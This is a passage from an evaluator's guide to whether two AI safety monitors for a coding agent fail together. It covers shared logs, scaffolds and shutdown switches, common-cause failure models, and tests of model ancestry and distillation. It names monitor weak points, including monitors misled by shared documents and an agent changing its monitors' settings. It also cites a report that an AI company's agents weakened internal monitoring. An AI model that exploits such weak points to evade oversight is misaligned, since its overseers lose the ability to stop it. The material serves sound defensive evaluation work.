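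Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the accuracy of such juries with the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. On two tests, the predictions were typically off by 7.8 and 9.3 percentage points. Allowing for correlated errors reduced the gaps to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

### What the remedies leave shared

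Held-out tests, which the developer doesn't use for selection, correct the bias from picking the best of several candidates and make it harder for a model to pass by memorising answers. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its public index of models from 20 to 45 percent over three versions to make memorising harder. But new questions from the same people will probably miss the same kinds of defect as the old ones. A held-out test is more informative about joint failure if different people write it, using different methods, and run it after both systems are final.

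Ground-truth labels remove the effect of the grader's affinity for answers like its own, because a wrong answer is marked wrong even if the grader would have given it too. For example, an evaluator can plant a security flaw in code and check whether each monitor reports it. But both monitors are still tested on the flaws the evaluator chose, and those can't include attacks nobody has thought of. Human labels also contain errors. Awuni and colleagues used labels from two annotators who agreed on only two thirds of the items.

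Using a grader from another family removes the extra marks that a judge gives its own family. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't always enough, since judges also favoured similar models from other families, and models' mistakes become more alike as their accuracy improves. A low CAPA score relative to both systems would be a better basis for choosing a grader than company names. Graders from different families can also share other biases. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner 55 percent of the time. In Ansari and colleagues' study, answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher, though longer answers may sometimes have been better. If one grader chooses the final versions of both Heron and Kestrel, the two systems are still in the same selection family, even if the grader is unrelated to either.

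## Find out whether the systems share inputs, tools or switches

Even if Kestrel had its own training run, data and tests, it could still fail at the same moment as Heron Guard, because both monitors may rely on the same software to see what Heron is doing and to stop it. That would put them in one actuation family. An evaluator with access to the system's design can often find this kind of link by reading a diagram, whereas a shared weakness in the weights shows up only in tests.

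### From input to effect

Suppose Heron, working as a coding agent, writes a command that would delete a customer's database. Five things must happen for the monitors to prevent the deletion.

1. The scaffold holds the command back and records it in a log, along with the files Heron has read.
2. A program takes the record from the log, shortens it if necessary, and puts it into each monitor's prompt below some standing instructions.
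3. Each monitor reads its prompt and any notes in its memory, then gives a verdict.
4. The scaffold collects the verdicts and calls the shutdown service if either monitor objects.
5. The shutdown service, which has permission to halt Heron, does so.

The monitors are separate only in step 3, and perhaps not even there. Two monitoring products can use the same host model, meaning the model that produces their output, and differ only in their prompts. A service can also pass some requests to another model, as Fable 5.2 does.

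If two monitors read the same log and it leaves out an action, neither monitor sees it. Suppose the log drops 1 dangerous action in 200, and each monitor independently fails to flag 1 in 100 of the logged ones. The share of dangerous actions that gets past both is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01², or about 51 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 with a perfect log. A third monitor reading the same log would reduce this only to about 50 in 10,000. Adding monitors can't bring the share below the failure rate of a component they all depend on.

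A log can also be complete but wrong, which is harder to notice. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors that read the same document tend to be misled together. Heron's developer could give the monitors different evidence, such as the command for Heron Guard and, for Kestrel, a record of what the command did in an isolated copy of the database. A misleading comment in the code might then fool Heron Guard without changing what Kestrel sees. But if the scaffold produces both records, a fault in it can still corrupt both.

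Shared instructions and memory can also link the monitors. If both prompts define a dangerous command as one that deletes or changes data, both monitors may fail to flag a command that sends the data to a stranger. If the monitors share a store of notes, a mistaken note from Heron Guard that deletions are routine in this project will reach Kestrel too.

If both monitors use one account, a single expired password can disconnect them both. If Heron has permission to change the monitors' settings, they protect against Heron only as long as it leaves those settings alone. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

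### Ariane 5 flight 501

A backup can have its own hardware and still fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. This happened on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996) reports the official inquiry's findings.

The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the rocket's main computer could switch over if the active one failed. Each system had its own computer, but their hardware and software were identical.

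The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the unit before launch, which kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off though it no longer served a purpose. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large about 37 seconds after engine ignition began.

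The backup unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same, which left the main computer with no unit to switch to. The active unit also sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the rocket broke up.

Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the fault is random, such as a broken chip, because the other unit probably doesn't have it. According to Lions and colleagues, the Ariane programme had a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. But a design error is present in both units from the start, and on this flight both received the input that triggered it. Likewise, running a second copy of Heron Guard on a separate server helps if one server breaks, but not if Heron Guard misclassifies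 a harmful action as harmless.

Engineers could have found the error on the ground. They had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software substitutes, partly because they considered the units already tested. Similarly, an evaluator who pastes sample transcripts directly into Heron Guard and Kestrel may test the monitors well, but doesn't test the log, the scaffold or the shutdown service.

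### The beta-factor model

Engineers can include such failures in their calculations with a simple method called the beta-factor model. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, calls it the most commonly used model of its kind. It is one of the preferred methods in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's widely used standard for electronic safety systems in industry.

The model deals with channels, each of which can perform the safety function without the others. It assumes that a channel fails either for a reason of its own or from a common cause that disables every channel at once. If λ is the rate of all failures in one channel and λ_c is the rate of those from a common cause, then

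β = λ_c/λ.

So β is the share of a channel's failures that hit the other channels too. If each of two channels fails with a small probability p when someone needs it, the probability that both fail is about

βp + ((1−β)p)².

The first term is the probability that a common cause makes both channels fail, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the channels are independent, β is 0 and both fail together once in a million demands. If β is 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million, so both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as independent channels would.

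When failures are this rare, β nearly equals the correlation between the two channels' failures. It is also roughly the probability that the second channel has failed, given that the first has.

Under this model a third channel adds almost no protection, because the common cause disables it too. Real common causes don't always disable every channel. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. It found three common-cause events among liquid-level sensors, which disabled nine, two and two sensors. A third channel could have helped in an event that disabled only two.

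That review mainly found that engineers had been too optimistic. The reliability handbook in use gave a β between 5 and 7 percent, depending on the equipment, while Hauge and colleagues suggested 11 to 20 percent. Their estimates are rough because the number of common-cause failures varied widely between installations and the result depends on the formula. For the level sensors, 13 of 54 dangerous failures belonged to the three events, and three reasonable formulas gave a β of 13, 18 and 24 percent.

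#### Why the standard values don't carry over to AI

Designers who have no failure data can estimate β from a checklist. A draft from IEC (1997) awards points if, for example, the channels use different technologies, their designers did not communicate, or different people maintain them at different times. The total score determines β, which ranges from 0.5 to 5 percent for the electronics and from 1 to 10 percent for sensors and actuators (the parts that act on the world, such as valves). The draft says its scoring tables rest on engineering judgement because no suitable data existed.

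The questions are useful for AI systems, but the numbers aren't. The draft covers only hardware, on the grounds that modelling software failures wasn't practicable, and IEC (2010) describes the later edition's method as one for "hardware-related common cause failures" too. A β of a few percent may well have been right for broken parts in Ariane 5's two units, but β was 1 for the software error. Mistakes by AI monitors are more like the software error, so a developer has to measure how often its own monitors fail together.

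One defence in the draft partly applies to Heron. If a shared cooling fan breaks, the channels overheat at different speeds, and the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. When the channels check each other, the system can detect the first failure and shut the plant down in time. Heron's scaffold could pause Heron whenever either monitor stops responding. This would help with outages, but not when both monitors are running normally and approve a dangerous command.

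### Shared parts

The beta-factor is best kept for common causes that are too numerous or obscure to list. If the evaluator knows that both channels need a particular part, that part should have its own term in the calculation. Rausand gives the example of two pressure sensors that connect to a pipe through the same tap. If solids block the tap, neither sensor detects high pressure, even if both are in working order.

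Hauge and colleagues describe a fire at one facility during which several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. At first this looked like an ordinary common-cause failure of the valves. Investigators then found that one hydraulic unit powered all of them. The unit had recently been overhauled, and air had probably remained in its lines. Hauge and colleagues say a calculation should ideally treat such a unit as a separate source of failure.

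Suppose each of the two monitors fails once in 1,000 demands, β is 0.1, and both need a shutdown service that also fails once in 1,000 demands. Protection fails if the service fails or both monitors do, so the probability of failure per demand is about 0.001 + 0.0001, or 1.1 in 1,000. The table compares this arrangement with alternatives. In those with two services, the services also have a β of 0.1, and either monitor can use either service.

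| Design | Failures per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|
| One monitor, one shutdown service | 2.0 |
| Two monitors, one shutdown service | 1.1 |
| Two fully independent monitors, one shutdown service | 1.0 |
| Two monitors, two shutdown services | 0.2 |

With one shutdown service, even perfect independence between the monitors would reduce failures by less than a tenth. Adding a second service would reduce them by about four fifths. A developer in this position should work on the shutdown service before spending months training a more independent monitor.

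Industrial systems can have the same imbalance. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a system that protects equipment from high pressure, with three sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. The system fails 1.29 times in 1,000 demands, of which the valves account for 1.05 and the electronics about 0.002. The valves are already duplicated, but the calculation uses a β of 10 percent for them, and by the association's formula about nine tenths of their contribution comes from common causes. So adding a second switch of the same design is an improvement, but causes that make both switches fail may soon become the largest remaining risk.

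The failure rate of a switch also depends on how often someone tests it. A shutdown service may break without anyone noticing until a monitor calls it. If such faults occur at a rate λ and staff test the service every T, a fault will have existed for T/2 on average when they find it, so the service is unavailable about λT/2 of the time. If it breaks once every ten years, it would be unavailable 5 percent of the time with yearly tests and 0.4 percent with monthly tests. Reaching the 1 in 1,000 assumed above would take weekly tests.

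This also assumes that the test finds every fault. In the 61508 Association's example, the total rises to 3.39 failures per 1,000 demands under more cautious assumptions, including that valve tests find only 85 percent of faults. For Heron, checking whether the shutdown service replies to a message is a weaker test than checking whether Heron stops.

Separating everything isn't always worthwhile. Hauge and colleagues point out that when a facility has many kinds of device, technicians get less practice with each and may make more mistakes. A small team maintaining two logs and two shutdown services could have the same problem. A single log may be good enough if it rarely fails and the team tests it often.

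### Links to trace

An evaluator should trace each system's inputs, tools and switches separately, then mark every one that the two systems share. The table is for an outside evaluator who can use the product as a customer and read what the developer has published.

| Link | What to ask | What an outside evaluator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Do both systems read the same document or record, and who can change it? | Documents the evaluator supplies, but usually not internal records |
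| Prompts | Do their standing instructions share definitions or exceptions? | Only what the developer publishes |
| Memory | Can both read the same notes, and who can write them? | Notes that the product shows to customers |
| Scaffold | Does one program prepare their inputs or collect their verdicts? | The whole program if it is public or the customer wrote it, otherwise very little |
| Host model | Which weights produce each answer, including when a service switches models? | Sometimes, from the documentation |
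| Permissions | Do they share an account, and can the system they monitor change their settings? | Access that the customer grants, but not the developer's internal permissions |
| Logging | Does one service record what both need to see, and would anyone notice if it stopped? | Usually nothing |
| Switch | What blocks the action, and does the action go ahead if the switch doesn't respond? | That something blocked a request, but often not which part did it |

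Internal permissions, logging and the switch are the links outsiders are least able to see, and each can disable every monitor at once. General statements from developers don't help much. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, "We are deploying misalignment monitoring broadly". From that, a reader learns that monitors exist, but not which log they read or who can turn them off. Outages provide some evidence, since two services that repeatedly go down together probably share something. But services that have never done so may still share a part that hasn't failed yet.

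An evaluator with inside access can ask the developer to disable one link at a time in a test copy of the system and record which safeguards stop working. This can reveal connections that are missing from the diagram. The test won't show whether two working monitors would both misjudge the same attack.

Access to documents may not be enough. On Ariane 5, several project partners had agreed to leave the conversion that later failed without protection against large values. Lions and colleagues found that the amount of documentation had unintentionally hidden this decision from outside reviewers. They recommended including reviewers from outside the project and having them examine the arguments, not just check that the required verifications had been done. For Heron, the evaluator could ask for a short list of everything that must work for either monitor to stop an action. If the developer won't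 say whether the monitors share an item on that list, the evaluator should assume they do.

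## Check whether two models share ancestry

Two models can descend from one training run and still have different names, sizes and owners. A system diagram can show that two monitors share a log or a switch, but it rarely shows where their weights came from. How well an evaluator can check ancestry depends on whether they have access to training records, weights or only outputs. With accurate training records, an evaluator can answer almost every question about ancestry. Weights can reveal copying that the records leave out, but they can't reveal distillation. Outside evaluators often have only outputs, which provide the weakest evidence.

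### With training records

One of the entries below can be enough to show that two models share an ancestor. For example, if Heron Guard's records list Heron's pretrained checkpoint as its base model, the two belong to one training family, whatever the other entries contain. To show that two models have no common ancestor, an evaluator has to check every entry for both models and for any models they came from.

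| Entry | What it settles | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Whether training began from another model's weights | Compare the weights with those of the named model |
| Starting weights | Whether two runs began from the same random numbers | Compare early checkpoints, including one saved after training began |
| Seeds | Which random choices the developer intended | Check that the starting weights really differ |
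| Data order | Whether two runs used the same text in the same sequence | See which tokens' weights have changed in early checkpoints |
| Teacher models | Whether the model learned from another model's outputs | Trace the source of each fine-tuning dataset |
| Merges | Whether the developer combined the weights of several models | Repeat the merge from the listed models and compare the result |

A recorded seed may never have taken effect. The main runs in *PolyPythias* vary the starting weights and the data order together. The released collection also includes three "weight-seed" versions of Pythia-160M, which were supposed to keep the original data order but start from new weights. In 2026, Tang and colleagues found that all three started from the same weights as the original.

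A check at step 0, before any training, would have missed the error. Tang and colleagues compared the 50 of Pythia-160M's 148 blocks of weights that start at random, because the other 98 start at the same fixed values in every run. At step 0, each weight-seed model differed from Pythia-160M by about √2 times the size of the weights. Independent starting weights should give this figure, because two random vectors a and b of equal length are almost at right angles in very many dimensions, so |a − b|² ≈ |a|² + |b|² = 2|a|². But at step 1 the same blocks matched Pythia-160M exactly. The first step had a learning rate of zero, so training can't have changed the weights, and something had apparently reset them.

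To confirm that the finished models came from the reset weights, Tang and colleagues looked at the rows of each model's token table that correspond to no real token. Training shrinks these rows but doesn't change their direction. In all three models, the cosine similarity between the step 1 rows and the final rows was above 0.999999997, where 1 means an identical direction.

Rare tokens can reveal the data order too. A token's embedding row stays the same until the token first appears in training, so the set of unchanged rows in an early checkpoint is a fingerprint of the text seen so far. Tang and colleagues found this way that three other models in the collection weren't trained in their documented data orders either.

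The weight-seed models are still separate training runs, and they finished about as far from Pythia-160M as models with a different data order. But anyone who used them to study the effect of different starting weights was comparing models with the same starting weights. Checking only the seeds, or only the step 0 checkpoints, would not have revealed this.

Records of the training data can also be wrong. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on a dataset that still contained duplicates, although it is documented as trained on the deduplicated version.

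### With the weights

If an evaluator has both sets of weights, *Independence Tests for Language Models* offers a test with a known false alarm rate. Its null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. The test treats only the starting weights as random. Everything else, including the data and its order, is part of a fixed procedure that turns starting weights into finished ones, so two models with independent starting weights always satisfy the null hypothesis.

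The test works because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. A hidden unit combines its inputs into one number, and a layer can have thousands of units. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. Random starting weights don't favour any order, and standard training methods treat all units alike, so training was just as likely to produce the reordered network as the original. The test has four steps.

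1. Measure how similar the first model's weights are to the second's, comparing units in the same position.
2. Make T copies of the first model, each with its hidden units in a new random order.
3. Measure how similar each copy is to the second model.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the original is. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(T + 1).

If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 versions, so with 99 shuffled copies a p-value of 0.01 occurs 1 percent of the time. But if Heron Guard came from Heron, unit 37 in one still resembles unit 37 in the other. Shuffling destroys that match, so the original would rank above all 99 copies.

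Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of copies, so the researchers also use a test that needs none. In each layer, they pair every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. If the models are independent, this pairing is a random permutation, and its correlation with the original order has a known distribution, which gives a p-value. The researchers then combine the p-values from L layers, p₁ to p_L, into one result using −2 Σ ln pᵢ, which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom when the models are independent.

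The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. These included pairs with Llemma, which was trained from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The evaluator sets the false alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold. At 0.01, we would expect one or two false alarms among the 141 unrelated pairs. The rate of missed relations is less certain, because the 69 related pairs reuse many of the same models and so aren't 69 separate trials.

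#### A version with fewer assumptions

Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this test by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. The test also works only if both models have the same architecture. A second version avoids both problems. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two signals, called "gate" and "up". The researchers run both models on the same text and pair their units twice, once by the gate signals and once by the up signals. The two pairings agree if the models are related, whatever order the units are in, but there is no reason to expect agreement if they are unrelated. If a model's layers don't use gate and up signals, the researchers first train a substitute that does to imitate those layers.

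This version has no exact guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and they were almost zero for every related pair. It still worked after the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 blocks of hidden units and trained the replacement from scratch. It can also locate the shared parts; for example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

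#### What weight tests miss

Neither version detects distillation, so Heron and Heron Mini would appear independent no matter how closely Heron Mini imitates Heron. *modelDNA* (2026), a more recent method, has the same limitation, which it attributes to weight comparison itself. In Thakur and Khoury's tests on GPT-2 models, fine-tuned and pruned descendants scored at least 0.855 for shared ancestry, while distilled students scored about zero, like unrelated models. Yet distillation had made the students agree with their teachers more often.

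A positive result can also be less serious than it seems. The null hypothesis is false for any two runs with the same starting weights, even if they have nothing else in common. But in the study of twins, sharing only starting weights hardly made models' failures more alike. An evaluator who gets a positive result should check whether the models share any training before concluding that they have the same weaknesses.

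Shared data can mislead methods that lack this kind of guarantee. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) continued training two unrelated base models on the same text, then tried to identify which of the resulting models came from the first. Several existing methods mostly responded to the similarity of the training text, but a fingerprint based on biases from the random starting weights identified the true descendant. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) presents a method that distinguishes between models of independent origin, models in the same series, and models with a shared base.

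### With outputs only

An evaluator who doesn't have a model's weights may first need to know which model a service is running. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes model equality testing, which compares a service's responses with a known model's responses to the same requests. This could reveal, for example, that the service sometimes switches to an older model.

Detecting a common ancestor is harder, because unrelated models can also give similar answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* compared models' outputs and found that Llama 2 was closer to two independently trained models than to Code Llama, which was built from it. Newer methods therefore look for similarities that unrelated models are unlikely to have.

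#### Unusual wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. It starts with 3,000 questions and selects 40 that the source model gets wrong consistently and confidently, and for which an unrelated model rarely picks the same wrong option. It then asks the suspect model each question four times, with the options in different positions. The score is the share of the 160 responses that match the source model's usual choice.

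In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original model on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model did so on 10. With 40 random questions, the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the fine-tuned version and 21 for the Qwen3 model.

Stemma detected 87.8 percent of related models in a test of 770 pairs, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated pairs. Four earlier methods detected between 7 and 19 percent. Most of that gap came from differences in prompt format, such as comparing a base model that continues raw text with a chat model. When every model received raw text, Stemma detected 89.8 percent and the best earlier method detected 81.6 percent.

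The changes to the related models included fine-tuning, merging and compression, so the method can withstand ordinary later tuning. In a separate test on deployed models whose instructions or settings had been changed, it still detected 93.5 percent. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test it against developers who try to evade detection, and they advise against basing a decision on a score alone.

These error rates suit ownership disputes, where a false accusation is the more serious mistake. For a redundancy claim, it is worse to miss a real link. If an evaluator initially thinks two models are as likely to be related as not, and the method doesn't flag them, there is still an 11 percent chance that they are related (0.122/(0.122 + 0.99)). The evaluator could lower the threshold to miss fewer links, but that would also raise more false alarms.

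#### Several possible ancestors

A model can have more than one ancestor, for instance if its developer merged two other models or fine-tuned one that someone else had already fine-tuned. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method for producing a list of likely ancestors from a pool of candidates. The method measures how far each candidate's outputs are from the target model's, then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If it is, the method moves that candidate to the list and repeats the test on the rest until none passes.

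The method aims to produce a list that contains every true ancestor in the candidate pool at least 95 percent of the time, with a guarantee that holds as the number of prompts grows. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both 96 percent of the time and had 2.1 models on average. The models had at most 3 billion parameters. An ancestor missing from the pool can't appear on the list, so a short list doesn't rule out other ancestors.

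When there are too many models to test every pair closely, *TokenPrint* (2026) offers a less intensive first step. It runs each model on 250 inputs and maps which models have similar outputs, so an evaluator can choose which pairs to test further.

#### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues' method gives exact p-values without access to the suspect model's weights, but it requires the order of the training data from one of the two runs. Language models predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model should not predict the later passages any better. The test therefore measures the correlation between a passage's position in the known training order and the probability the suspect model assigns to it.

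This correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but it becomes clear with enough passages. In tests of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most one in a hundred million in all but six cases. In three of the exceptions, later tuning had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The signal from an OLMo model's first pass through its data survived 2.3 trillion tokens of further pretraining, though detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

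The test can distinguish models that share a training run from models that share only training data, which simple output comparisons often can't do. For example, Pythia-6.9B and its "deduped" counterpart were trained on almost the same text in different orders. The deduped model's training order correlated with its own predictions but not with the other model's. A developer that won't publish its whole dataset could disclose the order of part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test can then show only whether a model descends from that developer's run.

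### Looking for a teacher

Weight tests miss distillation, so an evaluator has to check separately whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. Reading the training data for suspicious content isn't enough, because a student model can pick up traits even from lists of numbers its teacher generated.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and calculate

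score = ℓ_earlier − ℓ_suspect,

where each ℓ is the average loss that a model has on a candidate's answers. A high score means that later training made that candidate's answers more predictable. In controlled tests, the true teacher had the highest score for all 19 students, and as few as 32 training examples were enough to identify it. The loss under the suspect alone failed completely for two of the three teachers.

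This works well when the evaluator already knows that one of the candidates was the teacher. Deciding whether there was a teacher at all is much harder. The method was correct 83 percent of the time for new students of familiar teachers, but only 61 percent of the time for unfamiliar teachers. When Rawat and colleagues removed an unfamiliar true teacher from the candidates, the method wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases. It also detected only one of seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, the only teacher that didn't write out its reasoning.

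Hidden reasoning is a serious obstacle in practice, because many commercial models show users only a summary of it. For seven published models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method identified the teacher every time from its full answers, including the reasoning, but never from its final answers alone. The evaluator also needs the suspect model's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version, which a closed developer may not provide.

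Rawat and colleagues found signs that QwQ-32B had learned from DeepSeek-R1, but they call the evidence preliminary. Their method assumes a single teacher in the final stage of training, and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

A company that suspects others of copying its model has better options. If it can identify the suspect developer's queries in its logs, *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) proposes that an auditor test the suspect model on those same queries. Alternatively, the company can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its model's text in advance. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained student models on 40,000 watermarked passages and detected the pattern in about 80 percent of the students' own texts, compared with about 1.4 percent for students of an unmarked teacher. Heron's developer could use a watermark to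 check whether Kestrel was trained on Heron's outputs. Further training can weaken or remove some watermarks, so a negative result wouldn't rule this out.

### An unexplained match

Two models' answers can be strong evidence of a link even when the link is unexplained. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those, differing on only about four.

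Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. Across all pairs of models, the average was about 60 percent. Even two Llama models with a known relationship matched only 97 percent of the time. Yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3.

The models could match because they share weights, because one is a very close copy of the other, or because the leaderboard recorded one model's answers under both names. An evaluator can refuse to count them as separate safeguards without knowing which explanation is correct. Whoever claims that the models are independent should have to show it.

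### When ancestry remains unknown

When the ancestry of two models is unknown, the right default depends on the claim. For a redundancy claim, an evaluator should treat the models as one training family. For a transfer claim, it should assume they are different and test both. For a generality claim, it should count them as at most one run of the training method. These defaults prevent a developer from strengthening its case by withholding records.

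The table applies these defaults to a redundancy claim. "Unknown" in the last column means the evaluator should count the models as one family until better evidence is available.

| Evidence | What it can prove or strongly support | What it can't prove | What to assume if it shows no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | A shared base model, teacher or merged part | That the records are complete and correct | Separate families if checks of the weights and data agree, otherwise unknown |
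| Independence test on weights | Shared weights or starting weights | That neither model learned from the other, or both from one teacher | Separate runs, but unknown family until the evaluator has checked for teachers |
| Training order and queries | Descent from the run with the known order | That the models have no other common ancestor | Unknown |
| Behavioural fingerprints | A probable link that deserves closer checks | What kind of link it is, or that there is none | Unknown |
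| Tests for a teacher | The most likely teacher among the candidates | That there was no teacher | Unknown |
| Watermark in a teacher's text | That a student learned from that text | That it learned nothing from unmarked text or other teachers | Unknown |
| Nearly identical wrong answers | That the models don't fail independently on those questions | Why they match | Unknown |

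## Why separately trained models still fail together

Heron Guard and Kestrel may miss the same attacks even if every check confirms that they come from separate training runs and never learned from a common teacher. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when some of them hoped to make programs more reliable by having several people write separate versions of each one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

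In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. If the programs fail independently, a few mediocre ones can form a very reliable system.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each to write the decision software for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that a shared test wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all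 of them.

They then ran every program on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate across all 27 was 7 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once.

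Programs written at different universities also failed on the same tests, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the result. Of the million tests, Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323. Program 20, from Irvine, failed 936, including all 323 that Program 8 failed. If their failures were independent, we would expect fewer than one shared failure.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. That omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed because of it, the first did too. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more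 programs. The student with the most experience of real-time programming had made several of the shared mistakes.

Voting still helped a good deal. Across all possible groups of three programs, a majority failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program, so voting made failures roughly 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million, more than 600 times rarer than for a single program.

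### The critics' objections

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answer them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said 200 tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 tests only screened out unsuitable programs. The programs also failed much less often than those in an earlier experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where the average failure rate was 27 percent, though the UCLA test cases may have been unusually hard.

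Critics also complained that the experiment was a small classroom exercise. The programs averaged 554 lines, and the critics preferred a later UCLA experiment whose Pascal program had 1,288. Both are tiny by commercial standards, and all of these experiments used students. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't show that they make different ones.

Programs with different faults can fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently. The critics also said that the later UCLA experiment had produced different results, because its six programs contained very few identical faults. But the UCLA team published no test of whether failures coincided more often than chance would explain. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

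I think this settles whether separate authorship is enough for independence, but not how large the effect usually is. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the anti-missile task may be close to a worst case. Its software often combines several conditions and needs only one to be true, so a program that gets one condition wrong will still produce the right output if another is true. Mistakes therefore show only on inputs where every other condition is false, and those inputs are the same for every program. Bishop thinks this could make joint failures ten to a hundred times more common than independence implies, even if the underlying mistakes are unrelated. The NASA task allowed little of this masking, but its programs still failed together. By one estimate, a vote among three of them reduced failures only by a factor of four compared with a single program.

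### The same task for AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. They asked each model for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of those then passed all of a further million tests.

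Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. One very poor program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with it make up about three quarters of the expected 115. Because that program raises the expected count so much, the agents' lower ratio doesn't mean that their failures were closer to independent than the students', whose ratio was 10. Among programs in a single language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as expected.

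In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, the two programs failed exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form an obtuse triangle.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

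Some of this overlap may come from shared ancestry. One agent ran Google's Gemini models, and another ran Google's Gemma models. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models may have trained on earlier solutions, including their mistakes. Ron and colleagues tested only one task and generated one program for each combination of agent, model and language. Even so, their results give a clear reason not to treat different vendors and programming languages as evidence of independence.

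### Why hard inputs are enough

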